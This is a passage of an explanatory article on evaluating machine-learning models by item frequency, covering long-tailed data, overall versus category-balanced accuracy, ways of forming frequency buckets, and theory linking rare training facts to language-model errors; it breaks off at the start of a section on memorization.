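# Evaluating models on rare items: accuracy by frequency, and whether averages hide failures on the long tail

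## Skewed data, averages and the idea of scoring by frequency

Scoring by frequency means evaluating a machine-learning model separately on common and rare items. Evaluators group the items (object categories, words, facts) by how often they occur, then compute a score for each group as well as for the whole test. They do this because most data are skewed, with a few items occurring very often and most occurring rarely. A model that handles the common items well can therefore reach a high average while failing on most of the others.

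### Items, frequencies and long tails

An *item* is the unit whose occurrences an evaluator counts. In image recognition it is usually an object category, such as "bicycle" or one species of warbler. For a language model it may be a word, an entity (a person, a place, an organisation) or a fact. In *GUITAR*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) count the screen states that a software agent passes through while it operates an app. Two screens belong to the same state if they serve the same function in the task, even if they look different.

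The *training frequency* of an item is how often it occurs in the model's training data. For labelled photographs, this is the number of training images with that label. For facts, researchers must first decide what counts as an occurrence. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) use the example of which city the poet Dante was born in, and count the training documents that mention both Dante and the answer, Florence. They call this number the relevant document count. It is an approximate measure, since a document can mention both without saying where Dante was born.

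Evaluators can choose how often an item occurs in the *test*, separately from how often it occurs in the training data. Van Horn and Perona (2017), in *The Devil is in the Tails*, trained image classifiers on skewed collections of bird photographs but tested them on exactly 30 images of every species. Kandpal and colleagues used existing trivia questions, most of which concern facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents, so their test includes very few of the rarest facts.

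In a *long-tailed distribution* a few items account for most occurrences and most items occur rarely. The frequent items are the head and the rare ones the tail. The standard example is the vocabulary of a text. According to Zipf's law, which takes its name from the American linguist George Kingsley Zipf, the frequency f of a word is roughly proportional to one over its rank r:

f(r) ∝ 1 / r^α, with α close to 1

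Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the second most frequent word should occur about half as often as the first, and the third about a third as often. In the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English, "the" occurs 69,971 times and "of" 36,411 times, close to the predicted half. "And", in third place, occurs 28,852 times, while the law predicts about 23,300.

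If 1,000 items follow the law exactly with α = 1, the top 10 account for 39% of all occurrences, the next 90 for 30%, and the remaining 900 for 31%. The most frequent item occurs about as often as the 630 least frequent items combined.

Real text follows Zipf's law only approximately. Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, fitted three versions of the law to more than 30,000 texts, and the best version passed a statistical test on a little over 40% of them. Piantadosi (2014), in *Zipf's word frequency law in natural language*, argues that no simple curve is strictly right and that the shape is least certain for rare words. Part of the problem is that the usual plot takes a word's rank and its frequency from the same text. Even if all words were equally probable, some would occur more often than others by chance, and the plot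 would slope downwards. Piantadosi's remedy is to split the text at random, then take the rank from one part and the frequency from the other. Evaluators need only the skew, not the exact curve, but the uncertainty about rare words still affects them because they sort items by count, and the counts of rare items are the least precise.

Photographs have the same skew. Van Horn and Perona looked at photographs of birds taken by birdwatchers worldwide, street trees in Pasadena, and plants and animals on the site iNaturalist. In each case a few species had very many pictures and most had only a few, whereas the image benchmarks of the time had roughly equal numbers per category. Collecting more data does not remove the tail, because annotating more images turns up more rare categories, as Gupta, Dollár and Girshick (2019) point out in *LVIS*, a dataset of everyday photographs with outlined objects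 from more than 1,000 categories. Researchers often summarise the skew as an imbalance ratio, the number of training examples in the largest category divided by the number in the smallest. The survey *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2021) gives ratios of 256, 500 and 996 for three standard image benchmarks.

### Two ways to average

Suppose a test covers K categories. Category k has m_k test cases, and the model gets c_k of them right. There are two natural ways to turn this into one number:

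overall accuracy = (c_1 + … + c_K) / (m_1 + … + m_K)

category-balanced accuracy = (1/K) × (c_1/m_1 + … + c_K/m_K)

Overall accuracy is the share of all test cases that the model gets right. Category-balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each category, so a category with five test cases counts as much as one with five thousand.

Category-balanced accuracy is also called balanced accuracy or *macro recall*, as *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) notes, because a category's recall is the share of its cases that a model labels correctly. Overall accuracy is also called the *micro average*, and the two are equal when every case has exactly one right label. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) explains that each mistake is then one false positive for the category the model chose and one false negative for the category it missed, so micro precision, micro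 recall and accuracy are the same. In that guide's example, a model labels 80 of 100 cases correctly across three categories. Overall accuracy is 80.0%, but category-balanced accuracy is 74.4% because recall for one category is only 50%.

*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) interprets the two figures as probabilities. Overall accuracy estimates the chance that the model is right about a case drawn at random from the test set, so it depends on the mix of categories in that set. Category-balanced accuracy estimates the chance that the model is right when a category is picked at random first, and then a case within it. If an evaluator doubles the number of test cases in one category and the model errs on them at the same rate as before, overall accuracy will usually change but category-balanced accuracy will not. The two figures are equal when every category has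 the same number of test cases, which is why Van Horn and Perona, with 30 images per species, could report a single figure.

A *frequency bucket* is a group of items whose frequencies fall in one range and which evaluators score together. (Where to cut is a choice, and it affects the results.) However one cuts, overall accuracy is a weighted sum of the bucket scores:

overall accuracy = sum over buckets of (share of test cases in the bucket × accuracy in the bucket)

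Overall accuracy is exactly the sum of each frequency bucket's accuracy multiplied by its share of the test cases. A bucket's share is its test cases divided by all test cases, and its accuracy is its correct answers divided by its test cases, so their product is its correct answers divided by all test cases. Category-balanced accuracy splits up the same way, but each bucket is weighted by its share of the *categories*, and its score is the average of the category accuracies inside it.

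A bucket with 5% of the test cases can therefore never move overall accuracy by more than 5 points, even if the model's accuracy there rises from 0% to 100%. Such shares are realistic. *GUITAR* sorted the screen states of three applications into quarters by number of visits, and on average the most visited quarter took up about 52% of all steps and the least visited about 4%.

### An invented example

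This table uses made-up numbers to compare two models on the same test, which has 1,000 categories in three buckets. For simplicity, each model has the same accuracy on every category within a bucket.

| | Categories | Share of test cases | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head | 10 | 80% | 95% | 93% |
| Middle | 90 | 15% | 85% | 85% |
| Tail | 900 | 5% | 20% | 60% |
| Overall accuracy | | | 89.75% | 90.15% |
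| Category-balanced accuracy | | | 26.6% | 62.6% |

For model A, overall accuracy is 0.80 × 95 + 0.15 × 85 + 0.05 × 20 = 89.75. Weighting the same three scores by share of categories gives 0.01 × 95 + 0.09 × 85 + 0.90 × 20 = 26.6. The models differ by 0.4 points in overall accuracy and by 36 points in the category-weighted average.

Model B is 40 points better on the tail, which adds 2.0 points to its overall accuracy, and 2 points worse on the head, which subtracts 1.6. If it had scored 92% on the head, its overall accuracy would have been 89.35%, below model A's, even though it would still be right three times as often on nine-tenths of the categories. In a milder example from practice, *From Generalized zero-shot learning to long-tail with class descriptors* (2020) compares a new method with a simpler one on a long-tailed set of bird photographs. The new method leads by 2.7 points on category-balanced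 accuracy (60.0% against 57.3%) but by only 0.1 on overall accuracy (70.9% against 70.8%).

The test set affects how much of the difference the overall figure hides. Suppose the test cases followed Zipf's law, so that head, middle and tail held 39%, 30% and 31% of them. With the same bucket scores as before, model A would have an overall accuracy of about 69% and model B about 80%, so the difference would be clear without a breakdown by frequency.

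Whether to prefer overall or category-balanced accuracy depends on what one wants to know. Someone who meets cases in the proportions of the original test will see model A get about nine in ten right. The category-balanced figure of 26.6% describes a user who meets every category equally often, and there may be no such user.

Bucket scores are averages too. A tail score of 20% could mean that the model gets a fifth of the cases right in every rare category, or that it gets every case right in 180 categories and every case wrong in the other 720. *No One Left Behind* (2023) criticises the usual three-way split as a poor check on the worst categories, and proposes the harmonic mean of per-category recall, which falls towards zero if even one category's recall does. But rare categories often have very few test cases. If the invented test had 10,000 cases, the 900 tail categories would share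 500 of them, and many would have none. Gupta and colleagues chose not to release scores for single categories in their benchmark challenge, partly because such scores are unstable in the tail. Pooling rare items into a bucket loses detail but bases the score on enough cases.

### What people want to learn from a breakdown

There are at least three questions here, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

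One question is whether the model works on rare items. Scores by frequency bucket answer this directly, but only for the kind of item and the measure used. For example, White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, gave open-weight language models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, built from common, rare or very rare words. The models assigned lower probabilities to sentences with rarer words, but their accuracy at preferring the grammatical sentence fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points between the common and the very rare words.

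Tail scores can also help show whether a model can generalise from few examples. Van Horn and Perona concluded that the image classifiers of 2017 could not. A low tail score is weak evidence by itself, though, because rare items may be harder for some reason other than rarity. To address this, Kandpal and colleagues deleted the relevant documents for a set of questions and retrained a model without them. The model may also have learned the item but be unable to produce it on demand. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found that the strongest models they tested could reproduce 95–98% of a set of facts from Wikipedia when shown the text that leads up to the fact. Without a chance to reason first, the same models failed to reliably answer questions about 25–33% of the facts, and these failures were most common for rare facts. A high tail score can also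 mislead if the model saw the item in data left out of the frequency count.

Whether a model is safe to use where rare cases matter depends on how much harm its errors do, which neither average measures. If the categories in the invented example were diseases, model B would be much the better of the two but would still miss two in five cases of the rare ones. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, discuss an extreme case. Nearly all driving is uneventful, so most driving data contain little information about crashes and near misses, and a car as safe as a human driver would drive about 100 million miles on average before a fatal accident. They see the same problem in medical diagnosis and aerospace. When events are this rare, an ordinary test set may have no cases in the bucket that matters. Frequency is also a poor guide to importance. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia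 (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, observe that a fact rare on the general web may be basic knowledge in materials science or contract law, and they call for scoring by importance to the domain as well as by frequency.

The evidence on these questions comes from mathematical theory about errors on rare items, benchmarks with labelled categories and exact training counts, counts of the text that language models learned from, experiments that deliberately change an item's frequency, tests that separate stored facts from facts a model can recall, and audits of the metrics. Their results can conflict without anyone having made a mistake. Kandpal and colleagues found that the accuracy of BLOOM-176B, an open language model from 2022, rose from 25% to above 55% on trivia questions as the number of relevant training documents rose from 10 to 10,000. In White and Arase's grammar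 test, frequency made a difference of at most 2.6 points. But answering the trivia questions requires the rare fact itself, while a model can learn much of grammar from common words and apply it to rare ones. The studies also measured frequency differently, since Kandpal and colleagues counted in the training data and White and Arase had to use general word lists. And as Badhe and colleagues point out, researchers have no agreed definition of long-tail knowledge, so two studies that both report a score for "the tail" may have tested quite different things.

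## How frequency buckets are formed

Evaluators form frequency buckets by deciding what counts as an item, counting how often each item occurs in the training data, and dividing the range of counts into intervals. These steps determine what "the tail" means in a given study. Evaluators then score the model on each bucket and report how many items and test cases each bucket contains.

### Choosing the item

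Evaluators can often group the same test questions by the frequency of different parts of the question. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) has about 18,000 questions that each ask for one attribute of one entity, such as the author of a book. It groups all the questions by the popularity of the entity, and about half of them also by the popularity of the attribute. Language models did worse on rarer entities but not consistently worse on rarer attributes, so results on "rare" questions are hard to interpret unless the evaluator specifies which part is rare.

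Entities also have several names. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) adds the counts for "U.S.A.", "United States" and "the U.S." into one figure for the country. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) separates entity frequency, which counts every mention of the entity, from surface frequency, which counts only mentions under the exact name used in the question. A question that uses an obscure name for a famous person therefore involves a frequent entity but a rare surface form.

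### Counting occurrences

Counting labelled training examples gives the most exact frequencies. *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the benchmark ImageNet-LT, made by removing images from the photo collection ImageNet until each of its 1,000 categories had a chosen number of training images, between 5 and 1,280, so every category's count is known.

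Even when data is labelled, a category's frequency depends on what is counted. Gupta and colleagues count the images that contain a category rather than the individual objects. A single image can contain many objects, and one in their LVIS dataset has 294 labelled. They also merge synonyms with the help of WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, so that the count isn't split between words like "backpack" and "rucksack".

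Label counts don't include data the model saw outside the labeled dataset. Liu and colleagues trained their ImageNet-LT network from scratch, but for Places-LT, a companion dataset of scenes, they started from a network pretrained on other images, which are not in the counts.

The text that language models learn from has no such labels, so researchers must find the facts in it. To count relevant documents, Kandpal and colleagues ran an entity linker, a program that matches names in text to entries in a database. Processing 2.1 terabytes took about three weeks on a 128-core machine.

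To check their counts, Kandpal and colleagues took 300 trivia questions and, for each, read one of the documents they had counted as relevant. A third of these documents contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and about 40% were no help. Simpler counts, of documents that mention only the question's entity or only the answer's, did worse because they did not correlate with accuracy for questions whose two entities co-occurred fewer than five times.

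*From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) counts an occurrence of a fact only when both of its entities appear in the same sentence. A sentence that mentions the Boeing 747 and Boeing Commercial Airplanes counts as one occurrence of the fact that Boeing makes the 747, even if it doesn't state that relationship. The method misses a fact if its two entities appear in neighbouring sentences.

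Both methods depend on recognising entities, which plain text search does badly. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an article about the American football player Josh Allen, where "Buffalo" sometimes means his team, the Buffalo Bills, and sometimes the city, while "the team" also means the Bills. *LMEnt* annotates all of English Wikipedia using its hyperlinks, an entity linker, and a program that traces pronouns and descriptions back to names. When these annotations were used to retrieve passages, over 97% mentioned the right entity, even as more passages were retrieved per entity. With text search, the figure fell as low as 27%.

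In *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) study models trained on captioned pictures and estimate each category's frequency by counting the captions that mention it. They ask one language model for synonyms of the category, search the captions for all of them, and ask another language model to discard false matches, such as captions about tiger sharks or Tiger Woods for the category "tiger". The count still misses tigers that appear in a picture but not in its caption.

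Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, deal with this by also running an image tagger and counting a pair only if both the caption and the picture match. In the five datasets they examined, the caption and picture shared no concept in between 5% and 36% of pairs. Their caption search can still overcount, because it splits a name such as "night snake" into single words and looks for captions with both, so a caption about a snake photographed at night would also match.

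It takes less work to use an existing word-frequency list. White and Arase used one that gives Zipf values. A word's Zipf value is the base-10 logarithm of its occurrences per billion words, so a value of 3 means once per million words. The list's frequencies are for English in general, not the training data of any particular model.

Frequency lists are least informative about the rarest words. In *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), which tests whether compressed language models can still define rare words, six of the 429 words had a listed frequency of 0. A made-up word would also have had a frequency of 0, so the researchers had to show separately that the six were real.

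When a developer keeps the training data secret, evaluators use popularity as a proxy for frequency. Calderon and colleagues used Wikipedia page views. Sun and colleagues used votes for films, ratings for books and citations for articles. Where these were unavailable, they counted a scholar's works or the database entries about an entity. Votes and views measure what people look at, while database entries measure what someone has written down. The distributions also differ in shape, with 99.94% of film and television titles in the tail by votes, but only 83% of the entities in a general database by number of entries. Sun and colleagues left out recent films, books and articles because these had not had time to collect votes or citations.

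When a model's training data is secret, researchers can also count items in a similar public collection. For OpenAI's GPT-3, Kandpal and colleagues counted documents in OpenWebText, an open collection of web pages, and scaled the counts up. They also compared relevant document counts across five text collections and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. Udandarao and colleagues found correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 across four sets of captioned images. These results are good evidence that an item rare in one collection is usually rare in another, but weaker evidence that an item falls on the right side of a cut at 20 or 100 occurrences.

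### Cutting the range

*Fixed thresholds* are the usual choice when the counts are exact. On ImageNet-LT, Liu and colleagues report accuracy separately for categories with more than 100 training images, 20 to 100, and fewer than 20. In LVIS, a category is rare if it appears in 1 to 10 training images, common if it appears in 11 to 100, and frequent if it appears in more than 100. A category with 15 training images is therefore in the lowest bucket on ImageNet-LT and the middle one on LVIS.

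*Log-spaced bins*, in which each bin's upper limit is the same multiple of its lower limit, suit counts that range from a handful to millions. Kandpal and colleagues use factors of ten, with one bin for 1 to 10 relevant documents, the next for 10 to 100, and so on. *LongTail-Swap* (2025), a test of how well models learn rare words, uses doublings. Its lowest bin holds singletons, the words that occur once in the training text, and its highest holds words that occur at least 512 times. In a training set of about 100 million words, "codify" is a singleton, "outlived" occurs 4 to 8 times, "graduated" 64 to 128 times, and "stop" more than 512 times.

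Sun and colleagues divide entities into buckets by cumulative popularity. They sort the entities from most to least popular and add up the popularity scores from the top. Entities within the first third of the total are the head, those between one third and two thirds are the torso, and the rest are the tail. Their example has 12 entities with scores of 8, 4, 2, 2 and eight 1s, which add up to 24. The head is the entity with a score of 8, the torso is the three entities with scores of 4, 2 and 2, and the tail is the other eight. The buckets are much more uneven in real data. Of about 7.5 million film and television titles, 767 are in the head and 4,113 are in the torso.

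*Quantiles* fix the number of items, or of test cases, in each bucket. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* uses 20 bins with about the same number of test cases each. *BCL* (2026), which presents a method for extracting information from text, ranks the entities in its test set by training frequency and splits them into the top 30%, the middle 30% and the bottom 40%. Parashar and colleagues call the least frequent 20% of categories the tail and the rest the head. Quantiles guarantee that no bucket is tiny, but ties among the rarest items make the lowest buckets hard to separate. If half the items appear only once, frequency alone can't determine which of them belong in the lowest fifth.

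An *80/20 cutoff* is based on the rule of thumb that 20% of causes produce 80% of effects. *TailNLG* (Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues, 2026) applies it to Wikidata, the open database that accompanies Wikipedia, using the number of "claims", or statements, recorded for each entity. For each kind of entity, such as artists, the head is the top 20% of entities that account for 80% of the claims. The tail includes only those entities below the cutoff that have a Wikipedia page in just one of English, Italian and Spanish, so some entities are in neither group.

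Other evaluators compare *separated frequency windows*, deliberately leaving a gap between them. Calderon and colleagues compare facts from the least-viewed 20% of Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed 20%. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the 200 least frequent and the 200 most frequent entities of each type. A gap makes the comparison less sensitive to miscounting, because an item would have to be badly miscounted to land in the wrong group. However, the comparison omits the items in between, and the difference between the groups will usually be larger than between adjacent buckets.

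### One list cut three ways

Suppose 1,000 items have training counts of exactly 10,000 divided by their rank. The most frequent item occurs 10,000 times, the next 5,000 times, and the last 10 times. This table shows how many items each bucket gets under three of the rules. The bucket's share of all occurrences is in brackets.

| Rule | Head | Middle | Tail | Counts in the tail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
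| Thresholds at 100 and 20 | 99 (69%) | 401 (22%) | 500 (9%) | 10 to just under 20 |
| Equal shares of occurrences | 6 (33%) | 76 (34%) | 918 (33%) | 10 to 120 |
| Equal numbers of items | 333 (85%) | 333 (9%) | 334 (5%) | 10 to 15 |

The cut at one third of all occurrences falls partway through the occurrences of the seventh item. Under a strict reading of the rule, this item belongs in the middle bucket, as in the table. Putting it in the head instead would give 7 items in the head, 75 in the middle and 918 in the tail.

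Depending on the rule, the tail contains half, a third or more than nine-tenths of the items. The item at rank 90, which occurs 111 times, is in the head under the ImageNet-LT thresholds but in the tail under the *Head-to-Tail* rule. Under the LVIS thresholds, only the last of the 1,000 items is rare.

An 80/20 rule gives two more possible cutoffs. The top 20% of items (200) hold 78.5% of the occurrences, and it takes 224 items to reach 80%. The two cutoffs match exactly only at one degree of skew, so anyone who uses this rule should say which percentage sets the cutoff.

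More data also affects the rules differently. If ten times as much of the same material were collected and every count rose tenfold, the thresholds would put 999 items in the head, one in the middle and none in the tail, while the other two rules, which are relative, would give the same buckets. (In practice, more data would also bring in new rare items.) Thresholds are therefore better for asking how many examples a model needs, since a bucket covers the same range of counts in every dataset. Relative rules are better for asking how a model treats the less common part of a single dataset. They are poor for comparing tail scores between datasets, because the same label can cover very different counts.

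### Items with a count of zero

Some test items never appear in the training data, and most researchers drop them. Kandpal and colleagues discard questions with no relevant documents because they think the entity linker has probably made a mistake. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* gives the same reason and adds that a count of zero cannot be placed on a logarithmic scale. Gupta and colleagues remove categories without any training examples from the LVIS validation set.

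Liu and colleagues instead added pictures from categories outside the training set to their test and called these categories "open" classes. The model cannot name these classes, so the correct response is to mark the picture as unknown.

Whether to drop items with a count of zero depends on how reliable the zeros are. With labelled data, a zero means that the training set has no labelled examples of a category, and naming such a category is a different task from recognising a rare one. With counts from text, a zero can mean that the item is absent or that the search missed it. Dropping these cases avoids false zeros, but it also removes any questions whose answers never appeared in the training data, which are the extreme end of the tail. Keeping them in a separate bucket and reporting its size seems better than dropping them without saying so or mixing them with items that occur once or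 twice.

### Scoring and reporting the buckets

Evaluators sometimes have to correct a bucket's score for its mix of cases. White and Arase's grammar test has 67 kinds of sentence pair, and the most common kinds in a bucket would dominate a plain average. White and Arase therefore average within each kind first, then give every kind equal weight. At least 58 of the 67 kinds appear in every bucket, so the buckets test nearly the same grammar.

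Readers need both the number of items and the number of test cases in each bucket, because the two can differ widely. Sun and colleagues wrote equal numbers of questions for head, torso and tail, so only a third of their film and television questions are about tail titles, even though almost all titles are in the tail. The overall accuracy on their benchmark is therefore the plain average of the three bucket scores. It doesn't estimate how often a typical user gets a right answer or what share of all facts a model knows.

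A test that wasn't designed around word frequency may contain very few rare words. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) sorts training words into frequency bands, with cuts at about 80% and 95%, and measures how much of a benchmark's text falls into each band. For ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the rarest band held only 1.8% to 3.4% of the benchmark's words, depending on which of three training collections supplied the counts. A score on such a test gives little information about how a model handles rare words, even when the results are split by frequency.

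Evaluators often leave out buckets with few cases because their scores are unstable. Kandpal and colleagues do not plot buckets with fewer than 500 questions, and Udandarao and colleagues remove buckets with very few concepts. This makes the plots cleaner, but the missing buckets may be the rarest ones, so it helps to state how many items were left out.

### Scores without hard cuts

Hard buckets separate items with 19 and 20 occurrences as if they were different in kind, and they produce several scores instead of one. Christoph and colleagues propose two remedies. They tested eight small language models on multiple-choice questions about facts. Each model gets one sentence per possible answer, and its choice is the sentence to which it assigns the highest probability.

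Their weighted bucket score averages the bucket accuracies but gives rare buckets more weight:

w_i = exp(−λ × l_i) if l_i is at least 1, otherwise w_i = 0

weighted score = (w_1 × acc_1 + … + w_N × acc_N) / (w_1 + … + w_N)

Here N is the number of buckets, acc_i is the accuracy in bucket i, w_i is the bucket's weight, and l_i is its lower bound, the smallest count it includes. The constant λ sets how fast the weights fall, and Christoph and colleagues set it to 0.05. Buckets that start at 1, 8, 64 and 128 occurrences then have weights of 0.95, 0.67, 0.04 and 0.002, respectively. Facts that occur more than about a hundred times therefore have almost no effect on the score, and facts with a count of zero are left out.

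The weighted score still depends on where the bucket boundaries are set. Each bucket adds one term to the sum regardless of how many facts it holds, so splitting a low-frequency bucket in two nearly doubles the influence of its facts. Christoph and colleagues say they do not yet know a robust way to set the boundaries.

Their other proposal has no buckets. It is a curve for the probability that a model answers correctly about a fact that occurs x times in the training data:

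F(x) = 1 − (L0 + x0 / (1 + x)^α)

The part in brackets is the probability of an error. L0 is the error that remains however often a fact occurs, for instance because the test contains mistakes. x0 is the additional error at a count of zero. This additional error shrinks as x grows, and the exponent α sets how fast, so a model with a higher α gains more from each repetition. All the models share the same L0 and x0, but each has its own α. Adding 1 to x keeps the formula defined at zero, so facts with a count of zero can stay in the analysis.

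Christoph and colleagues fit L0, x0 and α using every answer of every model. A correct answer has probability F(x) under the curve, and a wrong one has probability 1 − F(x). They choose the values that maximize the product of these probabilities. The best fit had L0 = 0.00 and x0 = 0.88, so F(0) = 0.12, which means the models would correctly answer 12% of questions about facts with a count of zero. Some of these facts may be in the training text in a form that the sentence search did not detect, and in other cases the models may have made an educated guess.

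The highest α was 0.120, for a 360-million-parameter model with Meta's Llama architecture. With this value, a tenfold increase in 1 + x cuts the error by about 24%. Accuracy on the curve is 34% at 10 occurrences, 49% at 100 and 62% at 1,000.

α is useful mainly because it depends less on the choice of test questions. Christoph and colleagues drew two sets of 1,000 questions. In one set, 80% of the facts occurred fewer than eight times, and in the other, 80% occurred eight times or more. Overall accuracy differed substantially between the two sets, the weighted score differed less, and α differed least. This assumes that rare and frequent facts are equally hard apart from their frequency.

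Summarizing a whole curve with one number can also give a poor fit at some frequencies. The Llama-type model answered 85.4% of questions correctly when the fact occurred at least 1,024 times, but the curve with the published values reaches that level only at about 3 million occurrences. Most of the test facts are much less frequent, so they have the most influence on the fit. The bucket scores are a better guide to accuracy on the most frequent facts.

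The curve can still show how the cutting rule alone changes a result. Suppose the 1,000 items in the table are facts, with one question about each, and a model's accuracy follows the curve exactly with α = 0.12. If the buckets have equal shares of occurrences, the model scores 66.7% on the head and 39.4% on the tail. With thresholds at 100 and 20, it scores 54.7% and 36.2%, and with equal numbers of items, 47.8% and 35.4%. The gap between head and tail is 27 points under the first rule and 12 under the third, even though the model and its answers are the same.

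## What theory predicts about errors on rare items

A model may score low in the tail bucket because the training data lack the information it needs, or because the training method treated rare examples as noise. It may also have learned the rare item well enough but pick a common one whenever the evidence is mixed. Each of these causes has its own mathematical theory, with assumptions that limit what it can explain.

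### Estimating what the training data leave out

Suppose someone makes 10,000 random observations and finds 1,200 items that occur exactly once. How likely is it that the next observation will be an item not seen before? The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, is the number of singletons divided by the sample size:

probability that the next item is unseen ≈ 1,200 / 10,000 = 12%

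To see why, suppose we remove one of the 10,000 observations from the sample and treat it as the next one. Its item is new relative to the other 9,999 only if it is a singleton, meaning that it occurs nowhere else in the sample. Of the 10,000 observations, 1,200 are singletons.

The same reasoning works for items seen more often. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) gives the general formula for the combined probability of all items seen exactly r times, which is about (r + 1) × (number of items seen r + 1 times) / (sample size). If 450 items in the example occurred twice, the 1,200 singletons would have a combined probability of about 2 × 450 / 10,000 = 9%, although they make up 12% of the sample, so a singleton is usually rarer than its count suggests.

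*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) restates a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate is within 1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/n) of the true value, where n is the sample size. For 10,000 observations and 95% confidence, the margin is about 5 percentage points, so the true value in the example should lie between 7% and 17%. For a million observations, the margin is half a percentage point.

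If the true probability is very small, an estimate within this margin can still be wrong by a large factor, and no estimator avoids this for every distribution. For power-law distributions, *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) shows that the Good-Turing estimate converges about as fast as any estimator can.

The more serious assumption is that the observations are independent draws from one distribution. Training text violates this assumption because it contains many copies. If a web crawl stored every page twice, it would contain no singletons and the estimate would be zero, even though just as many facts would be missing. The estimate also gives only the combined probability of the unseen items, not how many there are, so the missing 12% in the example could be two thousand items or two million.

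### Errors on arbitrary facts

Kalai and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, use the Good-Turing estimate to bound a language model's errors on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. In their setting, each question has one correct answer, chosen uniformly at random from a set of possible answers and independently of all other questions. The training data are N random examples, each a question with either its correct answer or "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by N. With probability at least 99%, any model trained on such data satisfies

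error rate ≥ sr − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here W is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is.

The proof considers questions whose answers never appear in the training data. Their correct answers can be treated as if they were chosen at random after training, so the model can't distinguish them from wrong ones. By the Good-Turing estimate, these questions make up a share of about sr of future answered questions. A calibrated model outputs "I don't know" only about as often as that response appears in the training data, so it answers many of these questions anyway, and nearly all of those answers are wrong.

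Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts occur once in the training data, one should expect errors on at least 20% of birthday facts. This holds only for very large training sets. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so the 2/W term subtracts about half a point. With a million training examples, the next term subtracts another 11.8 points, which leaves a guaranteed error rate of 7.7% minus δ. With 100 million examples, the guaranteed rate is 18% minus δ. With 10,000 examples, that term is 90 points, so the bound doesn't guarantee any errors.

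The bound also depends on a calibration term, δ, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all answers it rates above 1/W and the total probability of those same answers in the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, because otherwise the model could lower its training loss by rescaling those probabilities. Later training can make δ large. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and says "I don't know" to everything else makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem because the program is poorly calibrated. The bound is therefore about pretrained models, and errors on rare facts are not inevitable for every system.

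An earlier version of this bound, from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not cover questions or "I don't know" answers. It also assumed that all unseen statements are about equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of the earlier bound becomes uninformative once the training set is large compared with the number of unseen statements, unless there is a further assumption about those statements' probabilities.

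Kalai and colleagues show that their bound is nearly tight by constructing a model that memorises every answer it has seen, even once, and guesses on the rest. Its error rate is close to the singleton rate, but it makes no errors on singletons, so the singleton rate should not be read as a prediction about singletons. All the model's errors are on facts with a count of zero, which Kandpal and colleagues and others drop from their tests.

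The theorem therefore doesn't explain why accuracy on trivia questions keeps rising as the number of relevant documents grows from 10 to 10,000. That rise must come from something the theorem leaves out. Real models don't learn every fact from one mention, and many documents counted as relevant don't state the fact. Models also have limited memory, and *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) derives errors from this limit alone, without relying on unseen facts.

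Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact recurred. They first used bigram models, which choose each entry based only on the previous one. They trained each model on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, then had it generate records. As the share of facts seen once went from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The slope of one half is consistent with the theory because miscalibration, which is subtracted in the bound, also rose.

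Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies and deliberately made them less calibrated by repeating some examples. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut false statements by about 40%, with the singleton rate held at 27.65%. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased false statements, while early repetition reduced them by 8–10%. The experiments support the general link between singletons and errors better than they support any exact formula. Miao and Kearns found that the coefficients varied too much between models to be worth setting to fixed values.

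### Why a model may need to fit single examples

If a model can't answer questions about facts it has never seen, how it handles items it has seen once matters a good deal. Neural networks routinely fit 95–100% of their training examples, including the odd ones, and still do well on new data. The traditional advice in machine learning is to be wary of isolated examples, because a model that fits all of them will also fit mislabelled ones and so may do worse on new data. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, uses the long tail to explain why neural networks do well despite fitting them.

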